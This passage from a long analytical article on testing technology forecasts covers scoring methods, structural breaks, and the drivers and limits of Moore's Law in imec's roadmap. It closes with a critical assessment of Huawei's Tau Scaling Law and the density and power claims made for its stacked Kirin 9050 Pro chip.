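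These numbers also show that half a doubling was the wrong margin for testing Halden's law. The law specifies its rate, so there is no error from estimating the drift, and A equals τ. The 95% margin is then about 0.45 doublings after one year and 1.0 after five. Even if the law were true, the observed value would have about a 31% chance of being more than half a doubling from the forecast at the end of the fifth year.

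A margin that widens with time is fairer to the law, but it makes the test slower. The new law and the old trend move apart by 0.15 doublings a year, so the gap would take about nine years to exceed the margin, or about 17 with θ at 0.63. Yearly density figures alone can't distinguish the two before the target date, which is a strong reason to include technical milestones such as Halden's test chip.

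### Scoring the forecast afterwards

Once the forecast date arrives, the error in doublings measures how far off the central forecast was. Applying Farmer and Lafond's drift to the 2013 solar panel price of $0.82 per watt gives a forecast of $0.30 for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical cost of $260 per kilowatt for that year, or $0.26 per watt. The error is log₂(0.26/0.30), or about −0.2 doublings, and slightly larger in magnitude after adjusting for inflation. The negative sign means that panels cost less than forecast.

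This is a good result for a ten-year forecast, but the 95% range was so wide, from about $0.07 to $1.26, that even a 50% price increase would have fallen inside it.

A probability needs a different score. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If Halden reaches its target, the baseline's 15% scores 0.72 and the new law's 50% scores 0.25. If Halden misses, the baseline scores 0.02 and the law again scores 0.25.

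One outcome is little evidence about either forecaster, so the score is useful mainly as an average over many targets. That average should also be compared with a baseline. About 37% of the technology forecasts that Mullins checked came true, and anyone who gave each of them a 37% chance would have averaged 0.23. A forecaster who can't do better than that on similar targets isn't adding information.

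Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges, and it should be close to 95% for 95% ranges. Lafond and colleagues used a more thorough test, finding the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome landed. If the distributions are right, a tenth of the outcomes should land in each ten-percentile band. Clustering at both ends means the forecaster was overconfident, while clustering in the middle means the ranges were too wide.

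Coverage matters because experts are often seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes falling outside their ranges, according to reviews of past forecasts described in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021). *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) found that statistical models based on Moore's and Wright's laws captured the actual 2019 costs of energy technologies better than experts did. The experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models'.

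A forecaster can achieve perfect coverage with ranges too wide to be useful, so the score should include their width. The outcomes also have to be reasonably independent. Halden's five yearly milestones are not, because a bad shock in 2028 would lower every later figure, and a single setback could therefore cause three misses.

### Do structural breaks defeat the method?

A structural break is a lasting change in a trend's rate, such as the one that followed when chip voltages stopped falling. One objection to Farmer and Lafond's formula is that it assumes a constant drift, so it will be least accurate after a structural break, when a planner most needs a warning.

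They answer that the test already includes such events. The 53 records contain several clear breaks, the forecasts span them, and the resulting errors are part of the pool that the formula has to match. They think breaks are not large and common enough to make forecasting useless. This is a good answer for an average technology, but it is less reassuring for a particular one.

Farmer and Lafond's series for hard drives has 20 years of data and a volatility of 0.32, so the 95% range for a four-year forecast is a factor of 4.4, or 6.8 with θ at 0.63. Rosenthal found a sevenfold gap in storage prices for 2014, four years into the slowdown, which is just outside the wider range. This doesn't refute the method, because one outcome in twenty should fall outside the range, and hard drives are famous partly because the forecasts failed. But someone who had planned for prices at the edge of the range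 would still have underestimated them.

Breaks can also affect many technologies at once. Meng and colleagues compared the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts made as if from various past years. Every method, including the statistical ones, underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. The formula gives a separate range for each technology, so a planner who relies on several related trends could find that all the forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

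Recent breaks are hard to detect, so a forecaster who waits for statistical proof of a slowdown will usually notice it late. For transistor costs, the average of five yearly changes has a standard error of 0.24/√5, or 0.11, ignoring autocorrelation. Five years in which the cost halved every 29 months, or every 12 months, would therefore be just about consistent with the long-run rate of halving every 17 months.

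Fitting the trend to a longer record gave smaller errors on average, but after a real break it keeps the old rate in the estimate, as happened with Koomey's law. It is safer to make one forecast from the whole record and another from the last five to ten years. If the two forecast dates are far apart, a plan that works only if the earlier date is right is fragile.

A cost decline can slow even when the trends behind it continue unchanged. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the investment cost of wind power into the turbine, which has become about 4% cheaper each year, and everything else, which hasn't become cheaper. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total. They therefore expect the cost of wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, even if neither trend changes. A single trend fitted to the total, and the error range around it, would miss this. The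 formula's range is best treated as a minimum, and a planner should widen it on the slow side when there is a specific reason to expect the trend to slow.

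## Checking what drives a trend and what could stop it

A backtest uses only past data, so it can't detect a limit that the technology hasn't reached yet. In 2003 a backtest of clock speeds would have looked excellent, although engineers already knew about the leakage that would help to stop them two years later. Before relying on a dated target, a tester should therefore also check what causes the trend:

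1. Name the mechanism that produces the improvement.
2. List the inputs that must keep growing.
3. Find the nearest physical and economic limits.
4. Compare the room left before those limits with the room the target needs.

### What made transistor counts grow

In 1975, Moore attributed 4.3 of the 16 doublings since 1959 to larger chips, 5 to finer lines, and the remaining 6.7 to cleverer design. The Computer History Museum's *2015* adds larger wafers and better processing to these causes.

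Larger wafers make each chip cheaper because many processing steps cost nearly the same for a large wafer as for a small one. Unlike the other drivers, they don't put more transistors on a chip. Going from 200 mm to 300 mm gave 2.25 times the area, but wafers have stayed at 300 mm since, so this source of savings has stopped growing.

imec's 2026 roadmap shows what the next doublings depend on. The height of a standard cell is the number of wiring tracks that run across it times the distance between neighbouring wires. At the N2 node, six tracks at 22 nm make 132 nm. Always Be Curious reports that imec expects to get down to three tracks with CFET, which stacks the two types of transistor in a logic cell instead of placing them side by side. If the cells of the A3 node in 2038 have three tracks, the planned gain in density breaks down like this:

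| Source of the gain | N2 (2026) | A3 (2038) | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates closer together | 48 nm | 39 nm | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Wires closer together | 22 nm | about 17 nm | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Fewer tracks per cell | 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 3.2 | 1.7 |

The split between wires and tracks is uncertain. imec gives 12 to 16 nm for the wires at A3. At 12 nm, a cell of the planned height would have about four tracks, so the saving in tracks would be only half a doubling. Even so, rearranging the transistors contributes more than moving the gates closer together. In 1975 Moore thought better packing had little left to offer, so anyone testing a scaling law should be careful about declaring a source of progress exhausted.

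### Did the forecast make itself come true?

Some people think the forecast itself helped drive the trend. According to the Computer History Museum, semiconductor companies saw Moore's Law as a benchmark they had to meet to stay ahead of competitors.

The industry also coordinated formally. The US Semiconductor Industry Association organised a national roadmap in 1992, and in 1998 it invited European, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese groups to join what became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Each edition listed manufacturing requirements for each future year, such as line widths and alignment accuracy, and marked in red those that nobody yet knew how to meet.

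Shared dates help companies coordinate when they depend on each other's products. A new lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto wafers with light, is useless without suitable masks and light-sensitive coatings. Different companies make these, and none wants to finish years before the others. Research can begin a decade before a technology is used, according to Tom's Hardware, so an agreed date is especially valuable.

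But transistor counts had been doubling about every two years since the 1970s, well before the first roadmap. Companies also sometimes beat the agreed dates. The 1994 US roadmap scheduled 130 nm for 2004, but Intel introduced it in 2001. Competition to beat the roadmap may explain this, in which case the pace came from rivalry as much as from the plan.

Coordination also didn't prevent the slowdown. DonanımHaber reports that logic density grew by about 50% a year from 1998 to 2010, doubling every 21 months, and grew much more slowly afterwards. The ITRS continued until its 2015 edition, so the industry still had a shared plan when progress slowed.

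Other shared targets failed. The clock speeds in the 2001 ITRS were far too high. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for a pilot line with 450 mm wafers in 2012, but the industry still uses 300 mm. High-NA lithography, which prints finer lines, is being adopted later than planned. In 2023 imec expected factories to adopt it in 2025 or 2026, but the 2026 roadmap introduces it with the A14 node in 2028, according to TrendForce. The machine was nearly on time, since Intel's first commercial one passed its acceptance tests in December 2025. Coordination helped to produce the machine but couldn't make it worth using by the planned date.

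We can therefore reasonably credit the roadmaps with getting suppliers ready at the same time, and perhaps with making progress steadier. But they can't explain why smaller transistors worked or why customers paid for them. Nobody can observe the same industry without the forecast, so we don't know how large its effect was.

The ITRS's successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), has less influence than the ITRS had. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2022 Update* (2022) describes its purpose as "technology assessment only", without regard to the commercial side of individual products. 大原's *FinFETを超えるGAA構造の威力！ Samsung推進のMBCFETが実現する高性能チップの未来* (January 2026) reported that the 2024 edition was still unfinished and that few people consulted the IRDS, and it used imec's roadmap instead.

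### The growing cost in research

A trend can hold steady while the effort needed to sustain it grows. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that keeping up Moore's Law took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

They didn't count people. They added up the research spending of semiconductor firms and equipment makers and divided it by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They then defined research productivity as

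research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

Research productivity here is the growth rate divided by research effort. Doubling every two years is a constant growth rate, so when research effort grew 18-fold, productivity fell to one-eighteenth of its earlier level. It fell by about 6.8% a year, and at that rate the research needed to maintain the trend doubles every ten years.

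One objection is that the money also paid for work other than doubling transistor counts. Over these decades, chip companies designed more kinds of products and worked on speed and power consumption. Rival firms also duplicate some of each other's research. For both reasons, the figure of 18 overestimates what the doublings alone required.

The choice of growth rate has the opposite effect. Bloom and his co-authors describe their result as about density but use a two-year doubling time. At Burg and Ausubel's later rate for density, which doubles every 33 months, growth at the end of the period was about 27% lower than the two-year rate implies, and productivity fell by a factor of 25.

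Critics can also question whether percentage growth is the right measure of output. A doubling added a few thousand transistors to a chip in 1971 and billions to a large chip in 2014, so researchers became far more productive if output is measured by transistors added. This is a serious objection to the paper's broader claim about ideas, but it matters less for testing a forecast stated in doublings, because each doubling has come to require more research effort.

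### The growing cost of factories

Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Moore's Law can continue despite this increase. Suppose a new factory makes the same number of wafers as one built four years earlier. If it costs twice as much but each wafer carries four times as many transistors, the factory cost per transistor has halved. If density doubles only every seven years, as imec plans, the factory cost per transistor would rise by about 8% a year.

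Rock's law has been a poor forecast recently. A large factory cost about $14 billion in 2015, so the law implies $79 billion for 2025. In March 2025 TSMC put its total planned investment in Arizona at $165 billion, for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. That is less than $28 billion per factory, even if the factories account for all of it, so the law overestimated the cost by at least 1.5 doublings. But the factories differ in size and product, so a fair comparison would use the cost for a given number of wafers a month.

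The cost of equipment is easier to see. Tom's Hardware put the price of the first High-NA lithography machine at $400 million. The alternative is to print one layer with several exposures on an older machine, which takes longer and creates more opportunities for defects.

A company can also stop competing to make the densest chips. GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer, did so in 2018 when it abandoned its 7 nm process. Shilov reports in *GlobalFoundries VP details FDX Fusion technology* that the company now plans to offer similar performance at a lower density, using flat transistors and less advanced lithography.

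### The nearest limits

The ultimate physical limit is usually too distant to help predict when a trend will stop. Silicon's crystal pattern repeats about every half nanometre. Shrinking a 48 nm gate pitch to that length, and shrinking the other dimension by the same factor, would give 13 doublings of density, or 26 years of progress at the two-year rate, but the transistors would stop working long before then.

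The gate pitch must leave room for the gate, an electrical contact and the insulation between them. A gate that is too short can't fully stop the current. A narrower contact has more resistance, and thinner insulation makes the transistor slower. These limits are why the gate pitch stops shrinking for several years in imec's plan, even though the industry will be able to print much finer patterns.

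The finest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

k × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture (NA) measures the range of angles over which the optics collect light, and k depends on the process. Always Be Curious gives a wavelength of 13.5 nm and lines of 13 nm for an NA of 0.33, or 8 nm for the High-NA machine's 0.55. Both imply a k of about 0.32. At the same k, a proposed machine with an NA of 0.75 would print lines of just under 6 nm.

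Wires need a gap about as wide as the line, so the smallest wire pitch is 16 nm with High-NA and about 12 nm with the proposed machine. These are the two ends of imec's range for A3. These machines operate in a vacuum, where the NA can't exceed 1, and even at that value the narrowest lines would be about 4 nm wide. Printing with this generation of light source therefore has a limit, but it is further away than the limit on gate pitch.

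Power is another nearby limit. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* notes that operating voltages have not dropped below 0.7 volts. imec lists power among five "walls", along with scaling, memory, sustainability and cost. The memory wall means that data can't reach the processor fast enough, so extra transistors may sit idle much of the time.

The scaling these limits allow can be compared with a target. Doubling density every two years from 2026 to 2038 would take six doublings, and imec's planned dimensions provide 1.7. Stacking could in principle supply the other 4.3, but it would require about 20 layers of A3 transistors, and the heat from all of them would have to escape through the same area.

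Density has much less room to grow without CFET. The forum user benb, in *IMEC Roadmap to 2A on TechTechPotato*, gives a wire pitch of 18 nm for the A10 node in imec's 2025 roadmap. With 5.5 tracks and a gate pitch of 42 nm, that makes A10 about 1.5 times as dense as N2, a gain of 0.6 doublings by about 2030. A target of one doubling by 2038 therefore probably still requires CFET or some other change to the cell, even though it looks modest compared with Moore's Law.

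### imec's roadmap as a dated plan

imec's plan runs from N2 in 2026 to A2 in 2041. Six steps in 15 years make 2.5 years per node, and earlier editions were more optimistic. In 2023 imec's *CFET to complete the nanosheet family in the logic technology roadmap* expected CFET "towards the end of the decade". PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until* gave the dates in the 2025 edition, which also had A14 in 2027 instead of 2028. The table includes a second version of the roadmap from 2026, reported by DonanımHaber, and the date for CFET that imec's chief executive reportedly gave in November.

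| Stated in | A7 | A2 | First CFET | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 2030 | 2036 | about 2032 | Tom's Hardware |
| 2023 | – | 2036 | about 2030 | imec |
| 2025 | 2031 | by 2039 | 2031 or later | PC Gamer |
| May 2026 | 2033 | 2041 | possibly 2033 | Always Be Curious, Shilov |
| 2026, second version | 2034 | 2043 | 2034 | DonanımHaber |
| November 2026 | – | – | 2036 | 凤凰网 |

In 2022 A7 was eight years away, and four years later it was seven years away. A2 went from 14 years away to 15. News reports aren't a perfect record of what imec said, since Tom's Hardware's article on the edition after 2022 puts CFET at A10 in one place and A5 in another. But reporting errors would probably make some dates earlier, and almost every change here is a delay.

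The technical evidence for CFET is encouraging but early. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* (September 2026) reported a new way of connecting the lower transistors from the back of the wafer. It raised their current fivefold, and the share of these transistors that survived manufacturing rose from 45% to 85%.

A survival rate of 85% is still very low for a circuit. If failures are independent, a circuit with ten lower transistors would work about one time in five. TSMC has shown a CFET test circuit of about 1,000 transistors. If half of them are lower transistors, more than 99.8% of those must survive for half of these circuits to work. A processor contains billions of transistors, so it would need a much higher survival rate.

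There are two ways to build a CFET. Making both transistors in one sequence requires very deep and precise etching. Making them separately is simpler at each step, but the manufacturer has to flip the wafer twice, which distorts it and makes the two sides hard to align. imec thinks the first method is the faster route for now. imec also describes two other options for A7: pushing today's transistors further, or dividing a chip into stacked layers made with different processes. A7 could therefore arrive on time without CFET, and a forecast that names only the node wouldn't specify whether manufacturers would use it.

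### Insiders, outsiders and incentives

Unlike an outsider extrapolating a trend, a company can use its budget and product plans to make its own forecast come true, as AMD did with its efficiency goal. The date it forecasts is therefore partly a commitment, and deserves more trust when the remaining work depends mostly on spending and organisation.

Insiders can still miss schedules they control. Rapidus sets its own schedule and has $15 billion in government support, but it postponed some of its chips. According to UA.News, the company blamed increasingly complex requirements from potential customers. An insider can also reach a promised number by sacrificing something the promise didn't cover, such as cost or power consumption.

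imec is between the two. It doesn't mass-produce chips, but 聯合新聞網's *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動* reports that TSMC, Intel, Samsung, NVIDIA, AMD and the lithography company ASML helped to draw up its roadmap. TSMC's own date for A14, 2028, matches imec's. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, since TSMC contributed to both.

imec also has an interest in the subject. It employs about 6,500 people and had revenue of €1.2 billion in a recent year, according to ETN's *Imec avasi fotoniikkalaboratorion Espooseen*, and imec describes its role as building trust in new technologies and reducing their risk. A roadmap with difficult but solvable problems is good for an organisation that sells help in solving them. If progress looked easy, companies would need less help, and if it looked impossible, they would stop paying for research.

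Incentives can bias a forecast in either direction. Jensen Huang declared Moore's Law dead while defending higher prices, and Intel defended the law while trying to sell its manufacturing process. Neither motive shows that the claim was false. A tester should ask for more evidence for claims that serve the author's interests and give more weight to claims that don't. imec had little obvious reason to exaggerate a delay to CFET, so if 凤凰网's report is accurate, the later date is more believable than an equally large shift to an earlier date would have been.

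A forecaster's stake in being right also matters. TSMC's customers design products around its next process, so missing a 2028 date would quickly damage TSMC's business, while a forecaster loses very little today by being wrong about 2041.

### When the cost outgrows the budget

Suppose a trend depends on an input whose cost grows at a yearly rate c, while the budget that pays for it grows at a lower rate b. The input takes up a share s of the budget now and can't exceed a share S. The trend can continue for

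T = ln(S / s) / [ln(1 + c) − ln(1 + b)]

years. In a hypothetical example, a chip maker spends 15% of its revenue on the input and can't spend more than 30%. The table uses two growth rates for the cost: about 7% a year, as in Bloom and his co-authors' estimate for research, and doubling every four years, as in Rock's law. All figures are adjusted for wages.

| Yearly growth in revenue | Cost grows 7% a year | Cost doubles every 4 years |
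|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 years | 4.0 years |
| 2% | 14 years | 4.5 years |
| 4% | 24 years | 5.2 years |
| 6% | 74 years | 6.0 years |

When cost and revenue grow at similar rates, a small change in revenue growth moves the end date by decades, so the calculation can't give a useful date. The end date hardly depends on revenue when cost grows much faster.

If revenue grows by 4% a year and costs double every four years, doubling the budget once extends the trend by only 5.2 years. Companies can double their budgets by merging or by taking over the sales of rivals that leave the market. Eight equal firms could do this three times before only one remained, which would add about 16 years in total.

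## Huawei's Tau Scaling Law and its 2031 density target

Huawei plans to raise the transistor density of its phone processors from 238 million to more than 400 million per mm² by 2031. That is an increase of about 70% in five years, much slower than Moore's Law, and adding a third layer of transistors would provide most of it. The Tau Scaling Law is about signal delay, so reaching the density target would be weak evidence for it. Huawei's schedule of clock speeds is a better test, and the first result is due in 2027.

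### From smaller transistors to shorter delays

He Tingbo, who leads Huawei's semiconductor business, presented the Tau Scaling Law on 25 May 2026 at a conference in Shanghai. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. SMIC, the Chinese company that now makes Huawei's chips, can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Huawei therefore needed a way to improve its chips without making the transistors much smaller.

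*A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He Tingbo, 2026) argues that shrinking transistors was useful mainly because it saved time. Smaller transistors switched faster, and signals had shorter distances to travel. The paper proposes measuring progress by delay, τ (tau), in transistors, circuits, chips and whole computer systems.

The symbol comes from the formula τ = RC, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026). R is a wire's resistance and C its capacitance, and their product determines how quickly the voltage on the wire can change. Both are proportional to length, so shortening a wire by 30% roughly halves its delay (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

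LogicFolding is Huawei's method for shortening the wires:

1. A processor calculates in steps, and circuits called flip-flops store the result of each step. The slowest route between two flip-flops, the critical path, limits the clock speed.
2. Designers split the circuits on that path between two layers of silicon instead of spreading them across one.
3. Copper contacts on the facing surfaces join the layers, a technique called hybrid bonding.
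4. Signals travel a few micrometres up or down instead of a longer distance sideways. The chip can then run faster, or run at the same speed on a lower voltage.

The contacts have to be very close together, because otherwise a signal must travel sideways to reach one. In the first chip they are 1.5 micrometres (μm) apart, about twice the 0.72 μm spacing of the top wires. He Tingbo wants this ratio below three and ideally close to one. She also says layers should be added only if the shorter wires save more time than the vertical connections add.

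### Does the law state a rate?

The May version of the paper does contain a rule:

τₙ₊₁ = τₙ / α

Here α is the factor by which delay falls from one generation to the next. He Tingbo puts it at about 1.3 a year for phones, 1.5 for self-driving systems and up to 10 for AI workloads. At those rates, delay would halve every 2.6 years for phones, every 1.7 years for self-driving systems and as often as every 3.6 months for AI workloads.

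It is unclear what to measure, because she writes τ as a function f of the delays in the transistor, circuit, chip and system but doesn't define f. Clock speed is the closest thing to a published record of τ for phones, since the time between two clock ticks is itself a delay. The fastest core in Huawei's Kirin phone processors went from 2.6 GHz in 2023 to 2.75 GHz in 2025 and 3.1 GHz in 2026, and her schedule puts it at 4 GHz in 2029. If it instead grew at her rate for phones, a factor of 1.3 a year, it would reach 6.8 GHz in 2029. That rate must therefore describe some other delay, perhaps the time a phone takes to complete a whole task.

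The rate for AI is even harder to test, since any slower progress is consistent with "up to 10". She also cites 381 chips that Huawei brought to production between 2020 and 2026 as support for the law, but they all predate its announcement.

The rule doesn't include transistor density, so the 2031 target doesn't follow from it. The paper also contains two versions of the target. In one passage, density rises "toward 400 MTr/mm² and beyond" between 2026 and 2035. In another, it reaches 400 MTr/mm² by 2031, and the paper lists this projection as evidence that the law has held up so far.

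### The dated claims

A second version of the paper, dated 3 July, added production data and plans for later chips, according to ChinaXiv's *“韬(τ)定律”实现半导体领域新突破*, a page of the Chinese preprint server that hosts it. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* gives the planned bonding pitches, meaning the distances between neighbouring contacts. With the paper's other dates, the main claims are:

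| Date | Claim | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Bonding pitch of 1 μm, more than 100 million connections | Yes, by cutting a chip open |
| 2027 | Clock speed of 3.39 GHz | Yes |
| About 2029 | Bonding pitch of 0.72 μm, more than 200 million connections | Yes |
| About 2030 | LogicFolding in the Ascend 990, an AI processor | Partly, since the claim sets no minimum amount of folding |
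| 2031 | Density equivalent to 1.4 nm, above 400 MTr/mm² | Only if Huawei specifies the formula and the area |
| 2035 | More than 100-fold growth in "hardware integration" | No, because it has no unit |

Huawei's connection counts add little information beyond the pitches. The company gives about 50 million, more than 100 million and more than 200 million connections for the three generations. On a die of 120.65 mm², the size of the first chip's dies, a square grid has 54 million contacts at a pitch of 1.5 μm, 121 million at 1 μm and 233 million at 0.72 μm. Only 10–15% of the contacts in the first chip carry signals.

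The claims for AI chips rest on geometry. Today's AI processors usually receive data and power through the edges of the main die. If each side doubles in length, the computing area grows fourfold but the edge only twofold, so each computing unit gets half as much data. Moving memory, power and optical links above or below the die lets them grow with the area. This is a good reason to expect more stacking, but it doesn't show how fast chips will improve. A 100-fold increase in nine years would need a doubling every 16 months, and observers can't check the claim until Huawei says what it will count.

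### How dense is the first chip?

The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei called Kirin 2026 before its launch. It went on sale in September 2026 in the Mate XT 2, a folding phone. Huawei gives the chip's density as 238 MTr/mm², compared with 155 for the Kirin 9030 Pro of 2025.

These figures come from the dimensions of a standard cell. The formula is partly garbled in the paper's text, but it appears to be

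density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

The research firm SemiAnalysis cut open the 2025 chip, which SMIC made on a process called N+3. It found a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*). With these values, the formula gives 2 / (57 × 228) transistors per nm², or 154 MTr/mm², almost exactly Huawei's figure.

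The STEEL Team and colleagues calculated only 113.4 for the same process using Bohr's weighted average. The results differ because Huawei's formula assumes two transistors in every gate pitch and no gaps between cells. For a three-pitch NAND gate, the formula counts six transistors instead of the actual four, so the gate's actual density is only 103. The flip-flop is denser and brings the average up to 113.4. Huawei's number is therefore closer to an upper limit. He Tingbo adds that the cells fill only 68% of the available area in a Kirin processor.

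The 2026 chip also has two layers. 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that the semiconductor researcher Kurnal photographed both dies and found that each measures 11.13 × 10.84 mm. According to the STEEL Team and colleagues, Huawei calculates density using the footprint, the area the stack covers, rather than the total silicon area. The table shows how much this choice affects the density. The Bohr figures for 2026 are conversions that assume the same ratio between the two measures as in 2025.

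| Measure | Kirin 9030 Pro (2025) | Kirin 9050 Pro (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footprint | about 140 mm² | 121 mm² | −14% |
| Total silicon | about 140 mm² | 241 mm² | +72% |
| Huawei's density, per mm² of footprint | 155 | 238 | +54% |
| Huawei's density, per mm² of silicon | 155 | 119 | −23% |
| Bohr density, per mm² of footprint | 113 | about 175 | +54% |
| Bohr density, per mm² of silicon | 113 | about 88 | −23% |

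Density per unit of silicon fell because of how Huawei filled the second layer, not because SMIC's process became worse, and logic density isn't a natural measure for a die that contains mostly memory. But the fall does affect cost. By Huawei's figures, each transistor now takes up about 30% more silicon than before, and bonding the dies adds further cost. The lower die may come from an older, cheaper process, which would offset some of the increase. He Tingbo calls the plan economically viable but publishes no cost per transistor.

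### Why reports give 28%, 53.5% and 55%

The increase from 155 to 238 is 53.5%, as TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports. Huawei's paper reports 55%. Rounding may explain the difference, because the cell dimensions give 153.9 for the older chip, and 238 is 54.6% above that.

The 28% figure is harder to explain. *Первый чип Huawei с технологией LogicFolding* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, attributes it to the website Huawei Central and doesn't define it. It could be the growth in the total number of transistors, which would be 30–32% if density per footprint rose by 53.5% and the footprint shrank by 14–15%. That is close to 28%, but this explanation is a guess. Without a definition, the 28% figure shouldn't replace the other two.

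The same article says the chip is 42% faster than its predecessor. But in a statement quoted in Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026), Huawei applies the 42% to the whole phone and credits software and cloud computing as well as the chip.

### What the teardowns found

Geekerwan, a Chinese channel that tests chips, had a laboratory cut the processor open. According to Tom's Hardware, the upper die holds the parts that do calculations, along with the modem and the image processor. The lower die holds mostly cache memory and the circuits that communicate with the camera, display and storage. In the large processor core, the caches sit directly beneath the units that load and store data.

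Putting the cache underneath makes engineering sense because it produces less heat than logic and gains less from a better process. 凤凰网 cites one analyst who infers from the photographs that SMIC made the upper die on N+3 and the lower one on the older N+2.

But it is a modest version of LogicFolding. AMD has sold processors with cache stacked on them for several years, and Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, compares Huawei's chip to those. A more ambitious version would divide a single block of logic between layers, gate by gate. He Tingbo writes that Huawei folded only selected critical paths and calls the design "deliberately conservative". The teardowns are consistent with this, although they don't show how many paths Huawei folded. A laboratory could count them by tracing the logic between flip-flops on both dies.

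### Performance and power

Huawei reports that the neural processing unit (NPU), which runs AI programs, uses 66% less power than its predecessor at the same performance. The graphics processor uses 58% less and the fast processor core 41% less.

The claim about the processor core changed between versions of the paper. The May abstract gives a 41% gain in power efficiency, while the English abstract of the July version gives a 41% reduction in power at equal performance. The July claim is stronger, because using 41% less power for the same performance means doing 69% more work per watt.

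The voltages support the July wording. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports that the core now runs at 0.9 volts instead of 1.1. Since switching power depends on the voltage squared, this alone saves 33%. Shorter wires with less capacitance could plausibly cut the remaining power by 12%, for a total saving of 41%. Lowering the voltage is also a sensible use of shorter delays, since a circuit with time to spare can run at a lower voltage.

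The NPU result is weaker evidence for folding. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei compared the two chips at 29 trillion operations per second, with the new NPU clocked 63% slower. To match the old NPU at that speed, the new one must do 2.7 times as much work per clock cycle, and it has 2.5 times the area across its two dies. Much of the saving therefore comes from using more silicon at a lower speed and voltage, which a designer could also do on a large flat chip. Geekerwan measured 68 trillion operations per second at full speed.

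Heat is the usual objection to stacking. In a September paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026), Huawei answers that moving data uses more energy than calculating with it, so the shorter wires in a stacked chip reduce heat. Huawei's figures make this plausible for the processor core. If the core uses 59% of the old power in 62.5% of the old area, as TechSoda reports, each square millimetre gives off about 6% less heat. But that comparison is at equal performance, and a core running at the full 3.1 GHz would need more power.

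Clock speed rose by 12.7%, but folding may not account for all of the increase. He Tingbo writes that a separate method for adjusting the timing of clock signals after manufacture added more than 5% to the chip's performance. The gap to competitors also remains large. The STEEL Team and colleagues found that the fast core of Apple's M5 laptop chip was 2.7 times as fast as the 2025 Kirin's. 凤凰网 reports a more favorable estimate from the research firm Bernstein, which puts Huawei's phone chips about three years behind Apple's, compared with four years for the previous generation.

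### What does "1.4 nm" mean here?

News reports made three different claims about Huawei's target. Caixin Global's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) reports that density will reach the equivalent of a 1.4 nm process. The headline of Caixin Global's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026) is about performance. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) describes the target as making 1.4 nm chips, which is a claim about manufacturing. Only the density claim matches the figure of 400 MTr/mm².

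Applied to the planned dimensions of imec's A14 node, Huawei's formula gives a rough density for "1.4 nm" of 2 / (45 × 115), or 386 MTr/mm². TechInsights estimates 313 MTr/mm² for TSMC's N2, and adding the 20% that TSMC promises for its own A14 gives 376. Four hundred MTr/mm² is therefore a reasonable density to associate with "1.4 nm", as long as density is measured per unit of footprint.

A14, however, reaches this density with one layer of transistors, and its users can also stack dies. The STEEL Team and colleagues applied Huawei's counting method to AMD's MI450X, an AI processor with an N2 die on top of a 3 nm one, and got 460 MTr/mm² for 2026. By the same method, they put Huawei's 2031 target at 295 MTr/mm².

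The density of Huawei's current chip can be misread in the same way. Caixin Global equates its figure of 238 with that of Intel's 18A process, but Intel's figure is for one layer. Comparing dates is also misleading. Fortune puts Huawei and SMIC about five years behind TSMC. Since TSMC's A14 is due in 2028, Huawei's 2031 target would reduce the gap to three years only if density per footprint is what matters to the customer.

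### Growth needed to reach the target

Raising density from 238 to 400 takes 0.75 doublings. Over five years, that is one doubling every 6.7 years, or growth of 11% a year. Doubling every two years would raise density to about 1,350 in the same period.

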